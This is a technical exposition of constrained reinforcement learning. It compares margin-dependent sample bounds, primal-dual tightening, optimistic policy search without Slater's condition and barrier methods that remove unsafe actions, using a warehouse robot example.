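A policy that is certain to break the rule at step 459 therefore meets a budget that appears to allow only a 1% chance of violation. To keep the violation probability at or below δ in an episode whose last step is T, the designer can set the budget to δγᵀ, because every violation has a weight of at least γᵀ. For δ = 0.01 and T = 300, the budget is about 0.0005, which also cuts the Slater margin by a factor of 20. When episodes have a fixed length, leaving the cost undiscounted is simpler.

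### How the amount of data depends on the margin

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much data an agent needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. They assume a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. With S states, A actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the number of samples is of order

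SA / ((1−γ)⁵ ε² ζ²),

up to logarithmic factors, if the policy must meet the budget with no error. Vaswani and colleagues use the term strict feasibility for this requirement. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, and the number falls to SA/((1−γ)³ε²), the same as for a problem with no constraint at all.

For a safety rule that some policy can obey, ζ equals the budget d, so cutting the budget from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the strict bound by 100. At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, the strict bound is 10¹⁰ times the relaxed one.

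The algorithm behind the strict bound shows where the margin enters:

1. Sample the same number of next states for every state and action, and estimate the transition probabilities.
2. Tighten the budget by a small amount κ.
3. Solve the constrained problem in the estimated model, alternating between the best policy for the current λ and a dual step. Keep λ below a ceiling of order 1/((1−γ)ζ).
4. Return a random mixture of the policies found along the way.

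Tightening by κ can reduce the reward by about λ*κ, and λ* can be as large as 1/((1−γ)ζ). To keep the loss below ε, κ must therefore be of order ε(1−γ)ζ, which is 10⁻⁶ when ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.001. The error in the estimated costs must be no larger than κ. Because this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ζ².

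Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, because such a small error in the cost can make the best policy look infeasible. But their proof uses a special family of problems, and problems with automaton costs may need fewer samples when the budget is small. When violations are rare, the violation count also has low variance, so the number of episodes needed to estimate a violation probability near d to within 10% grows as 1/d rather than 1/d². However, this applies to checking one fixed policy, and learning involves comparing many.

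Later papers find a similar dependence on the margin in other settings. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, replace the simulator with an agent that has to play through whole episodes of H steps. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes under strict feasibility and SAH³/ε² under relaxed feasibility. They define the budget as positive, which excludes the zero-violation case. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) treats large problems that can be described by m known features. In a master's thesis on such problems, Xingtu Liu proves an upper bound of order m²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) and a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of 1/(1−γ). For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) builds hard cases in which a safe choice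 earns nothing and clears the threshold by ζ, while a choice that earns 1/2 misses it by ζ.

The relaxed bound suggests that a designer can reach a violation probability of 0.001 with fewer samples by leaving the budget at zero and accepting an error of ε = 0.001. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues then trains against a slightly looser budget, 3ε/8, which creates a margin if some policy obeys the rule. The guaranteed reward is v(0) − 0.001. If the designer instead sets d = 0.001 and demands strict feasibility, the guaranteed reward is v(0.001) − ε. This second guarantee is about 0.1 higher, entirely because the larger budget lets the policy use the shortcut.

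### What "zero constraint violation" means

In several papers, "zero constraint violation" means that the expected cost does not exceed the budget, not that the agent never breaks a safety rule. With a budget of d = 0.001, a policy with zero constraint violation can still break the rule 1,000 times in a million episodes.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, achieve this by tightening. An ordinary primal-dual method leaves a small error, which may put the cost slightly above the budget. They therefore train against d − κ instead of d and choose κ large enough to absorb the error. (They write the constraint as a utility that must be at least 0, and raise the threshold to κ.)

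The algorithm works on the linear program for occupancy measures and does not need the transition probabilities. In each of T rounds, it picks a state and action, mostly according to its current estimate of the best occupancy measure and occasionally at random, and samples one next state from a simulator. It then updates the multipliers with a gradient step, keeps them within limits set by the Slater margin, and multiplies each entry of the occupancy estimate by an exponential factor. The final policy comes from the average of these estimates.

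The loss of reward from tightening has a simple bound. For an automaton cost, take the best policy for budget d and replace it with a compliant policy in a fraction κ/d of episodes. The expected cost falls to at most d − κ. The reward falls by

(κ/d) (v(d) − v(0)),

so the best policy for the tighter budget loses no more than this. For the two routes with d = 0.001 and κ = 0.0002, the loss is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which is exact. For a general margin φ and total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Bai and colleagues obtain a loss of at most κ/φ, provided that κ is no more than half of φ.

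The required κ shrinks as 1/√T, so the loss shrinks at the same rate as the algorithm's other errors. To come within ε of the best reward, the algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero constraint violation. The number also grows as 1/φ². The scaling makes this rate look better than that of Vaswani and colleagues, who calculate that it is worse by a factor of 1/(1−γ) on the usual scale.

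The guarantee also holds only on average over runs of the algorithm. If half the runs produced a policy with a violation probability of 0.0015 and the other half produced one with 0.0005, the average would meet a budget of 0.001. The strict guarantees of Vaswani and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are stronger in this respect, because they hold for the returned policy with high probability.

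Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queue with room for five customers, where the agent controlled the arrival and service rates. In 200 simulations, tightening the constraints kept both average constraint values within their limits and gave a similar reward to training without tightening. Each constraint function could be positive or negative, so the policy had room to meet tighter constraints, which it would not have with an automaton cost and a zero budget.

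*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy Gradient* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) extends the idea to policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. Its algorithm needs a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε⁴, down from 1/ε⁶ for an earlier method without tightening. The guarantee covers the average cost of all the policies produced during training, so some of them, including the last, may exceed the budget if others stay far enough below it.

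The formula for κ in this paper shows how demanding a small budget is. With one constraint and K iterations, κ includes the term

2 / ((1−γ) φ √K).

The tightened problem is feasible only if κ is at most φ. For φ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, meeting this condition takes at least 4 × 10¹⁶ iterations. In the paper's experiment, on a random problem with ten states and five actions, κ was 0.5. That value removed the constraint violation without slowing the growth of the reward, but it is 500 times a budget of 0.001.

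Ying, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also tighten the constraint, but for more general objectives, such as imitating an expert. In their basic method, the reward shortfall and the constraint violation both shrink as T^(−1/3). Tightening removes the violation without changing the rate for the reward shortfall. They too assume Slater's condition.

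None of these methods can tighten a budget of zero, because the new budget would be −κ and no policy has a negative number of violations. The dual problem then has no finite solution, and dual ascent raises λ by at least ηκ after every batch, even if the robot has stopped breaking the rule. In the two-route example, λ would eventually pass 100 and enforce compliance, but it would keep rising after that.

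### Tightening a small positive budget

A designer can combine the two changes by allowing a budget d and training against d − κ, with κ below d, which leaves the learning algorithm a margin of d − κ. If κ is too small, estimation errors may push the true cost above d, but as κ approaches d, the margin shrinks and the theoretical upper bound on λ becomes very high.

The table shows the trade-off for the two routes with d = 0.001. The ceiling on λ is 1/(d − κ), because breaking the rule can add at most 1 to the reward. The last column gives how many test episodes it takes for κ to equal two standard errors of the measured violation rate.

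| κ | Remaining margin | Best reward | Ceiling on λ | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 9.09 | 1,111 | 400,000 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 9.08 | 1,250 | 100,000 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 9.05 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

Giving up half of the budget is sensible here, because the reward falls by only 0.05 and the number of test episodes falls by a factor of 25 compared with κ = 0.0001. The optimal multiplier is 100 in every row, so the higher ceiling does not hurt an algorithm that finds that value. The same tightening would reduce the reward more in a problem where v is steeper near zero.

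Liu and colleagues choose a much smaller κ, ζε/(2H), to keep the reward nearly optimal. With H = 100 and ε = 1, this is 0.5% of the margin ζ, or 0.000005 for d = 0.001. Their bound on the reward lost during training has one term proportional to κ/ζ, which accounts for the stricter budget, and another proportional to 1/(ζ − κ), which accounts for the difficulty of optimising with the remaining margin.

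### Shrinking the budget during training

A designer who eventually wants a zero budget can start with a larger one and reduce it in stages. Slater's condition holds at every stage, so the multiplier remains bounded and can fall as well as rise. If each stage halves the budget d and the number of samples needed grows as 1/d², each stage needs four times as many samples as the one before. The earlier stages together need only a third as many samples as the last one, so reducing the budget gradually adds little to the total. It also lets the agent learn the task before the rule becomes strict.

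If the budget shrinks in every episode, how fast can it shrink? Suppose the robot uses its whole budget d_k in episode k.

| Budget in episode k | Expected violations in a million episodes | Expected violations in the last half million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1/√k | 2,000 | 586 |
| 1/k | 14 | 0.7 |
| 1/k² | 1.6 | 0.000001 |

With a budget of 1/k², the expected number of violations stays finite however long training lasts, so with probability one the robot eventually stops breaking the rule. But an agent that learns only from observed violations cannot follow this schedule, because it sees almost none and so cannot judge whether it meets the current budget. Even at 1/k, the most recent half of its experience contains less than one violation on average. At 1/√k, that half contains several hundred, enough for a reasonable estimate, but the total number of violations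 keeps growing.

How the schedule ends also depends on how v behaves near zero. On the two routes, the robot takes the shortcut less and less often, and its reward approaches 9, the best reward for a compliant policy. In the speed problem, it drives ever more slowly, and λ grows without limit. In the free-waiting problem, the robot waits longer at each stage but always crosses eventually, so it never approaches the policy that a zero budget requires.

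The algorithms of Bai and colleagues use a smaller tightening κ for longer runs, so the training budget rises towards d rather than falling towards zero.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Many of these guarantees apply to an average or a random mixture of policies, but engineers usually deploy a single policy at the end of training. A last-iterate guarantee covers that final policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves one for agents that have to explore large problems without a simulator. The method rewards randomness in the policy and adds a quadratic penalty on λ, which damps the oscillations of ordinary primal-dual training. In a small synthetic problem, it was stable and oscillated less than the version without these terms.

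The theory still assumes Slater's condition, which bounds the multipliers by H divided by the margin. If some policy can obey the safety rule and the budget is d, the margin is again d. With H = 100 and d = 0.001, the bound is 100,000, although a multiplier of 100 is enough for the two routes.

A small budget also requires very high accuracy. For problems with finitely many states, Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes needed from order ε⁻¹⁴ to order ε⁻⁶. With d = 0.001, ε must be well below 0.001 to keep the error in the cost small compared with the budget, so the factor ε⁻⁶ exceeds 10¹⁸.

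Lu and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian method has the same factor, but its last-iterate guarantee does not need a strictly feasible policy.

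## Learning with no strictly feasible policy: an impossibility result and an algorithm

Without a strictly feasible policy, an agent has no spare budget to cover its estimation errors. In the paper that wrote the CMDP as a linear program, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm learning from a fixed dataset can guarantee zero violation when Slater's condition fails. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that does not need the condition and whose total violation grows only as √T over T episodes. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the algorithm still allows some violation.

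### Two actions that finite data cannot tell apart

Chen and colleagues write the constraint as a utility, which is a cost with the sign reversed, and require its expected discounted total to be at least 0. Their example has no reward, so the agent's only task is to satisfy the constraint. A run goes round the following loop:

1. The agent waits in a start state for a random time and then moves to one of S decision states, all equally likely.
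2. In the decision state, it chooses action a or action b. One of these is fair and leads to a state called Good or a state called Bad with probability 1/2 each. The other is biased and leads to Bad with probability (1 + ϖ)/2.
3. Good has a utility of +1 per step and Bad has −1. After a random stay, the agent returns to the start.

The agent knows neither the size of the bias ϖ nor which action is fair in each decision state. A string of S hidden bits, θ, records which one it is. If a policy picks the biased action in a fraction w of its decisions, its total utility is

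J_u = −Kϖw,

where K is the expected discounted time spent in Good and Bad together, about 32 for γ = 0.99. The total is 0 if the policy always picks the fair action and negative otherwise. There is therefore exactly one safe policy, and it has no slack.

The dataset consists of N independently drawn transitions and includes both actions in every decision state, so the difficulty does not come from poor coverage. With ten decision states, γ = 0.99 and the best coverage that the construction allows, a million transitions include each action in each decision state about 330 times, and the rest come from other states. Suppose ϖ = 0.02, so that the fair action leads to Bad with probability 0.50 and the biased one with probability 0.51. Each observed frequency has a standard error of about 0.028. An agent that picks the action with the lower observed frequency of Bad will be right only about 60%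 of the time, for a total utility of about −0.26. Choosing at random gives −0.32, and the agent has no third, more cautious action available.

About 140 million transitions would separate the two actions by three standard errors. But a smaller ϖ would then defeat the larger dataset. For any algorithm and any N, Chen and colleagues choose ϖ in proportion to 1/√N. They then take a large collection of bit strings, any two of which differ in at least a quarter of the decision states. By Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well data can identify one of many possibilities, N transitions hold too little information to identify the right string. The agent therefore errs in a fixed fraction of the decision states on average, and its expected violation is at least of order

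min( 1/(1−γ), √( SC / ((1−γ)³N) ) ),

where C measures how thinly the data cover the safe policy. Four times as much data halves this lower bound, but no finite amount reduces it to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that Slater's condition is necessary for zero violation. This conclusion applies to the worst case. For example, if no action could ever break the rule, Slater's condition would fail because there would be no slack, but every algorithm would achieve zero violation.

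If some policy meets the constraint with a margin of φ/(1−γ), Chen and colleagues' algorithm can tighten the constraint. It then uses on the order of 1/(φ²ε²) transitions to find a policy that meets the original constraint with high probability and earns within order ε of the best reward.

### What changes with automaton costs

The proof uses both positive and negative utilities. The safe policy visits Bad as often as Good and is safe only because their utilities cancel, so no single observation can show that an action is unsafe. Automaton costs cannot cancel, and in the corresponding problem with these costs, one action never breaks the rule while the other breaks it with probability ϖ. One observed violation therefore identifies the unsafe action.

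The proof also lets ϖ be arbitrarily small, which is a problem for automaton costs too. If ϖ = 0.001, 330 trials of the unsafe action contain no violation 72% of the time, and the agent has to guess. No finite dataset can therefore guarantee zero violation in every such problem. However, the violation probability that can go undetected after n trials is of order 1/n, whereas the bias that can go undetected in Chen and colleagues' problem is of order 1/√n. If the designer knows that every unsafe action breaks the rule at least 1% of the time, the probability that 1,000 trials of a given unsafe action contain no violation is at most about 0.00004. This is why methods that remove unsafe actions can finish learning in finite time.

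### Regret and positive violation

An agent that learns by acting can collect more data, but it may break the rule while doing so. Researchers therefore track its regret and total violation over training. The total violation is the sum of J_c(π_t) − d, where π_t is the policy in episode t.

This sum allows good episodes to offset bad ones. The positive violation does not, because it adds up only the excesses over the budget, as Stooke and colleagues did in their PID experiments:

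Σ_t max( 0, J_c(π_t) − d ).

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, argue for this stricter measure because avoiding a collision today does not undo yesterday's car crash.

With an automaton cost and d = 0, J_c(π_t) is never negative, so taking the maximum has no effect and the two measures are equal. If the cost is undiscounted and counts every breach, both equal the expected number of violations during training.

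### WC-OPS: a new feasible set in every episode

The algorithm in *Beyond Slater's Condition* is called Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search, or WC-OPS. It has no multiplier. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Carry out the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. For each action in each state, average the observed costs and subtract a bonus, which makes the action look safer than the data suggest. After N visits, the bonus is √(2 ln(2XAT/δ)/N) for a single constraint, where X and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is a small failure probability.
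3. Build a confidence set for the transitions, which contains every table of transition probabilities close enough to the observed frequencies.
4. Build the estimated feasible set. It contains every occupancy measure that is possible under some table in the confidence set and whose estimated cost, after the bonuses, is within the budget.
5. Choose the next policy from this set, balancing a higher estimated reward against a large change from the current policy.

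With high probability, the true costs and transitions lie within these margins of error in every episode. The estimated feasible set then contains every truly feasible policy, including the best one, so the agent's regret against that policy is of order √T. The chosen policy may break the rule, but only by an amount comparable to the bonuses and the error in the transitions. These shrink as 1/√N after N visits, and summing over T visits gives about 2√T. No step divides by the Slater margin, so the bounds hold even when the margin is zero.

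In the two-route example, each trip counts as one decision and the budget is zero. With T = 1 million and δ = 0.01, the bonus is about 6.3/√N. If the robot takes the most rewarding route that still looks feasible, and the observed violation rate equals the true probability p, it uses the shortcut until the bonus falls below p, which takes about 39.6/p² trips.

| Shortcut's violation probability | Trips before the robot gives it up | Violations in a million trips |
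|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 396,000 | 3,960 |
| 0.0063 | 1,000,000 | 6,300 |
| 0.001 | more than 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The worst case is a shortcut with a violation probability of about 6.3/√T, which is just too small for the learner to detect before training ends. The learner detects more dangerous shortcuts sooner, and safer ones cause fewer violations. At a zero budget, though, a single violation proves that the shortcut is forbidden, so waiting for 3,960 violations is very wasteful.

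The table also assumes that the designer rounds negative cost estimates up to zero. WC-OPS does not, because it allows costs between −1 and 1. Without rounding, the long route's estimated cost is zero minus its bonus, and the algorithm uses this negative estimate to offset the cost of more shortcuts, even though the route's true cost is not negative. In the example with p = 0.01, the robot would use the shortcut on about 99% of the million trips.

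### Comparison with earlier bounds

The best earlier algorithm for both fixed and changing constraints had regret and violation of order √T/ζ² or T^(3/4), whichever was smaller. With T = 1 million and ζ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, √T/ζ² is 10 million and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| √T/ζ² | 10,000,000 |
| T^(3/4) | 31,623 |
| √T, for WC-OPS | 1,000 |

The earlier bound is therefore 31,623, about 32 times the new one. The version with ζ is smaller than T^(3/4) only if ζ is above about 0.18. The T^(3/4) bound still applies when the margin is zero, so learning without Slater's condition was already possible, but slower.

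Even the √T rate was already known for costs with fixed probabilities, which include automaton costs in an unchanging environment. Stradi and colleagues credit it to OptCMDP, a 2020 algorithm that solves an optimistic linear program in every episode. SV-OPS, from the paper on hard constraints, extended the rate to rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. WC-OPS adds a guarantee for constraints that change arbitrarily, and it gives more weight to recent costs when the violations exceed a threshold.

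That last guarantee has little value for a zero budget. It ensures only a fraction α = ρ/(1+ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, where ρ is the slack that a policy can keep in every state and action it uses. Automaton costs leave no slack, so ρ and α are both 0.

The constants are also large. For episodes of L steps and one constraint, the proven limit on positive violation is 18LX√(2TA ln(2TXA/δ)). In a modest problem with 10 steps, 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.01, this limit exceeds the largest possible violation until about 190 million episodes.

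### Experiments and computational cost

Stradi and colleagues tested WC-OPS on small synthetic problems, with about ten runs each. When rewards and costs had fixed probabilities, its regret was similar to OptCMDP's and lower than that of a method with a multiplier. Its violation was clearly lower than both methods' in one problem and similar in another. When the rewards changed arbitrarily, WC-OPS had lower regret than OptCMDP and a similar violation. The random costs were either −1 or 1, so negative costs could offset positive ones, which cannot happen with automaton costs.

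The paper gives no run times, but the fifth step requires a convex optimisation in every episode, with one variable for each combination of state, action and next state. The theory also requires a separate copy of each state for every time step. For the warehouse, with 1,200 product states, five actions, five possible next states and 100 steps, that comes to 3 million variables. Dual ascent, by contrast, updates λ with one addition. It must still improve the policy, but neural networks can do that in problems too large for a table of occupancy measures.

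A multiplier can also work without slack, at least in a related problem. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (Yu, Lee and Lee, 2026) studies an agent that picks a point from a convex set in each round and then learns its loss and cost. In the usual analysis, Slater's condition pulls the multiplier down, which keeps it stable. The paper's method instead stabilises the multiplier by adding an adaptive regulariser to its update. When the constraints are random with a fixed distribution, expected regret over T rounds is of order √T and expected violation is of order √T log T.

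### Why the two theorems agree

A total violation of order √T over T episodes means an average of order 1/√T per episode. Ignoring constants, the total is 1,000 and the average is 0.001 after a million episodes, compared with 10,000 and 0.0001 after a hundred million. Training longer makes the typical policy safer, but the guarantee never rules out further violations.

If an engineer stops after T episodes and deploys the policy from one of them, chosen at random, its expected violation is of order 1/√T. This matches the rate in Chen and colleagues' lower bound, which is of order 1/√N for N transitions, although their agent learns from fixed data instead of exploring. Exploration would not help much in their problem, because an exploring agent has to distinguish the same fair and biased actions. If ϖ is about 1/√T, it cannot do so reliably within T episodes, and its errors add up to a violation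 of order √T.

### Constant violation when a margin exists

With a positive margin, the total violation can stop growing. The paper on hard constraints by Stradi and colleagues gives an algorithm, CV-OPS, that requires a strictly feasible policy to exist but not to be known in advance. CV-OPS first selects policies only to bring costs below the budget, regardless of reward. This phase ends once the accumulated slack clearly exceeds the possible estimation error. A random mixture of the policies used so far then becomes the baseline, with an estimated margin of at least ζ/2. From then on, a second algorithm, S-OPS, mixes this baseline with policies that earn more reward and, with high probability, meets the budget in every episode.

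All the violation therefore occurs in the first phase. Its length does not depend on T, but the bound grows as 1/ζ⁴. Ignoring constants, this is 16 episodes for ζ = 0.5 and 100 million for ζ = 0.01. At ζ = 0.01, √T exceeds the bound only after 10¹⁶ episodes. Stradi and colleagues note that a better subroutine would reduce the factor to 1/ζ². √T would then exceed the bound after 100 million episodes.

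At a zero budget with automaton costs, the first phase never ends. The stopping rule requires accumulated slack, but none can accumulate because the measured cost is never below zero. The agent would keep trying to reduce violations and never start optimizing the reward.

Some dependence on the margin ζ is unavoidable. Stradi and colleagues construct two problems, each with one state and one constraint. If an algorithm keeps its violation below order √T in the first, its regret in the second is at least of order √T/ζ. For a million episodes and ζ = 0.01, this order is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm such as WC-OPS, which accepts a violation of order √T.

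If the agent already knows a strictly feasible policy, it can use S-OPS from the first episode and avoid violations altogether. Let w be a cautious estimate of the new policy's cost and β the baseline's cost. Whenever w exceeds the budget d, S-OPS runs the baseline with probability

(w − d) / (w − β).

Suppose the baseline is the long route, with β = 0, d = 0.01 and w = 0.05. The robot takes the long route 80% of the time and tries the new policy the other 20%, so its expected cost is at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. A baseline with a small margin m leaves little room for such trials. Zuo and Stradi improved the regret bound for S-OPS from order √T/m² to √T/m. Their own algorithm first searches, without exceeding the budget, for a baseline with at least half the largest possible margin. Automaton costs make this search unnecessary, because every compliant policy already has the largest margin,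 d.

At d = 0, the formula gives w/w = 1. The cautious estimate w is above zero for any policy the robot has not fully explored, so the robot would take the long route on every trip and never learn whether another route is also safe.

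## Barrier learning: removing unsafe actions instead of pricing them

S-OPS gets stuck at a zero budget because it has to estimate the size of each policy's cost. A zero budget requires compliance with probability one, so even a one-in-a-million risk of violation rules out an action, and the agent only has to find out whether a violation is possible. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses this fact to build an algorithm that removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices and needs neither a multiplier nor Slater's condition. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves that a version of this algorithm finds every unsafe action in finite expected time.

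### The barrier function

Let D be 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, like the automaton cost. The barrier function of a policy π is

B^π(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D₁) + log(1 − D₂) + … ],

where the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Since log 1 = 0 and log 0 = −∞, the sum is 0 on a trajectory without violations and −∞ on any other. If −∞ has any positive probability, the average is also −∞. So B^π(s, a) is 0 if the agent complies with probability one, and −∞ otherwise. The optimal barrier B*(s, a) is the largest value that any policy achieves. It is −∞ when nothing the agent does afterwards can reduce the risk to zero.

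The optimal barrier satisfies a Bellman equation, which links each state to the next:

B*(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B*(s′, a′) ].

To learn B*, the agent starts with a table of zeros and makes this update after each step:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

The agent never again chooses an action whose entry is −∞. The update has no step size because it does not average outcomes. A single bad outcome permanently sets an action's entry to −∞. A safe action's entry stays at 0 because the action never causes a violation or leads to a state without a safe action.

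Rewards do not appear in the update for B. Castellano and colleagues call this independence of safety from reward a separation principle, and prove it for bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. The agent can learn B from violations and use the same experience to learn the long-run reward of the remaining actions by ordinary Q-learning. If the designer later changes the reward, the barrier stays valid, whereas the smallest exact multiplier may change. A softmax policy restricted to the remaining actions gives the removed actions exactly zero probability.

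The barrier is the limit of a penalty λ per violation as λ grows, but Castellano and colleagues take the limit for each policy before they compare policies. In the free-waiting problem, crossing after n rounds has value 1 − λ2⁻ⁿ, which falls to −∞ for every n as λ grows. Never crossing has value 0, so it is the best policy, as the zero budget requires. The Lagrangian dual instead takes the best value over policies for each λ first, which gives 1. The barrier therefore has no duality gap, although an agent would need infinitely many table entries to learn it in this problem.

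### A violation that is unavoidable two steps ahead

Suppose the alarm is on and the warehouse robot stands at a junction above a steep ramp that leads down into the forbidden corridor. At the junction, it can wait or enter the ramp. On the ramp, it can brake or coast, but either way it slides from the upper ramp to the lower ramp and then into the corridor. There are four product states. Three combine the automaton state Alarm with the junction, the upper ramp or the lower ramp, and the fourth is Violated. Once the robot is on the upper ramp, it is certain to violate the rule two steps later.

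| Trip | Actions | Entry that falls to −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | enter, brake, brake | lower ramp, brake |
| 2 | enter, brake, coast | lower ramp, coast |
| 3 | enter, brake | upper ramp, brake |
| 4 | enter, coast | upper ramp, coast |
| 5 | enter | junction, enter |

On trip 2, braking on the upper ramp keeps its value of 0 because the robot has not yet tried coasting on the lower ramp. By trip 3, both actions on the lower ramp have a value of −∞, so the update passes −∞ back to the upper ramp. After trip 5, the robot always waits at the junction. A filter that looks only one step ahead would still let the robot enter the ramp.

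Castellano and colleagues end an episode as soon as the agent reaches a state with no permitted action, so only the first two trips in the table end in a violation. This works in a simulator, or if someone can catch the robot. On a real ramp with no one to catch it, the robot would slide into the corridor on all five trips. Storing past steps and repeating the update on them would cut the five trips to three, because the robot would not have to re-enter the ramp just to pass −∞ back to an earlier state.

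### The detection-time theorem

The theorem of Castellano and colleagues assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action. The learner repeatedly picks a state-action pair at random from those it has not yet removed, samples one step and updates the barrier. Let N be the number of pairs and ρ a lower bound on every transition probability that is not zero. The expected number of samples until the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

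(L + 1) (N/ρ) ln(N + 1).

The lag L measures how far ahead a violation can become unavoidable. It is the number of layers into which the unsafe states can be sorted. The first layer contains the states in which every action might cause a violation on the next step. Each later layer contains the remaining states in which every action might cause a violation or lead to an earlier layer. The paper's formal definition of the later layers omits immediate violations, but the proof needs them. On the ramp, the lower part is the first layer and the upper part is the second, so L = 2.

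For 100 pairs, a smallest transition probability of 0.01 and a lag of 3, the bound is 4 × 10,000 × 4.615, or about 185,000 samples. It comes from counting the samples needed to find the unsafe pairs one layer at a time. If k unsafe pairs remain in a layer, a random draw picks one of them with probability at least k/N, and the sample then exposes it with probability at least ρ. The expected wait is at most N/(kρ), and summing over k gives (N/ρ)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). The extra 1 in L + 1 accounts for unsafe actions in states that also have a safe one.

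The published proof replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N with ln(N + 1), which is slightly too small. For N = 100, the sum is 5.19 and ln(N + 1) is 4.62. The bound still holds because the layers share the 100 pairs. Even with the worst split, 25 pairs per layer, the exact sums give about 153,000 samples. The proof also assumes that any possible immediate violation has probability at least ρ. A bound on state transitions alone does not guarantee this, but the assumption holds in the product MDP because a violation there is itself a transition into Violated.

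The theorem bounds an average. The corresponding bound for finding every unsafe pair with 99% probability is about 1.03 million samples. Neither bound depends on a Slater margin, a discount factor or a required accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the standard bound for finding a policy within 0.1 of the best reward at γ = 0.99 is on the order of 10 billion samples for 100 pairs. Castellano and colleagues argue that finding unsafe actions is the easier problem because the learner only has to detect a violation, not estimate how often it happens.

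In the two-route problem, the first violation comes after 100 tries on average and removes the shortcut for good, whereas dual ascent needed about 1,000 violations. If the shortcut's violation probability were one in a million, the robot would take it a million times on average before removing it, but would still violate the rule only once.

Until then, an entry of 0 means only that the robot has not yet seen a violation. As with a fixed dataset, no number of trips without a violation proves a route safe unless the designer knows a lower bound on the risk of unsafe routes.

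### Experiments in a maze and with a steered robot

Castellano and colleagues tested the method in a small maze where hitting a wall was a violation. The shortest path to the goal ran through a narrow corridor where two of the four actions led into a wall. Over 1,000 runs, the barrier agent and an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to reach the goal at about the same speed, but the barrier agent's collisions levelled off while the ordinary agent kept hitting walls.

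The ordinary agent also gave each collision a reward of −∞, so it too learned which actions were bad. But it picked an action at random one time in ten, and in the corridor half of these random actions hit a wall. The barrier agent explored only among permitted actions, and since the maze had no randomness, each action that led into a wall could cause at most one collision for it. The experiment shows the benefit of excluding known violations from exploration, but it does not test detection when violations are rare.

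Castellano and colleagues tested a robot that moved at constant speed through a 5-by-5 square and had to avoid the walls and a central obstacle. They divided the square into 21 × 21 cells, with eight headings and eight steering commands, for 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot first spent two million episodes learning the barrier, then used Q-learning to reach a goal. They compared it with a robot that used Q-learning alone.

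The robot with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 test runs at every stage the team tested. The ordinary robot reached it in only 49 runs after 20,000 episodes, and the same number after 50,000. This comparison leaves out the two million episodes used to learn the barrier, 40 times as many as the ordinary robot had at the later test. Those episodes may still be worthwhile if the robot has many tasks to learn in the same room.

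The robot with the barrier kept further from the obstacle than the ordinary robot, probably partly because of the grid. A cell is about as wide as the distance the robot travels in one step. If an action causes a collision from one corner of a cell, the barrier removes that action for the whole cell, even if it is safe from the opposite corner.

### An allowance of whole violations

For a rule such as "at most three entries", where the state includes the remaining allowance, the agent would seem to need a separate barrier for each allowance, but Castellano and colleagues show that one table is enough. Its entries are minimal budgets. The minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest allowance with which the agent can take action a in state s and still be certain to stay within the limit. It satisfies

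k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ 1_d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where 1_d is 1 if a violation can happen on the way from s to s′, and 0 otherwise. An agent with a remaining allowance of k may take any action with k*(s, a) ≤ k.

The maximum covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. Suppose an action leads to a clear aisle with probability 0.999 and otherwise to a dead end, which the robot can leave only by entering the forbidden corridor twice. The action's minimal budget is 2. The algorithm computes the table by setting every entry to zero and applying the recursion until nothing changes. Starting from zero matters because adding the same number to every entry of a solution gives another solution, and only the smallest is correct.

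Allowing some violations can make an infeasible rule feasible. If the conveyor belt can carry the robot into the corridor at most once per episode, an allowance of one violation is enough. But if the robot runs forever and keeps encountering the belt, the minimal budget is infinite, because the violations will eventually exceed any finite number.

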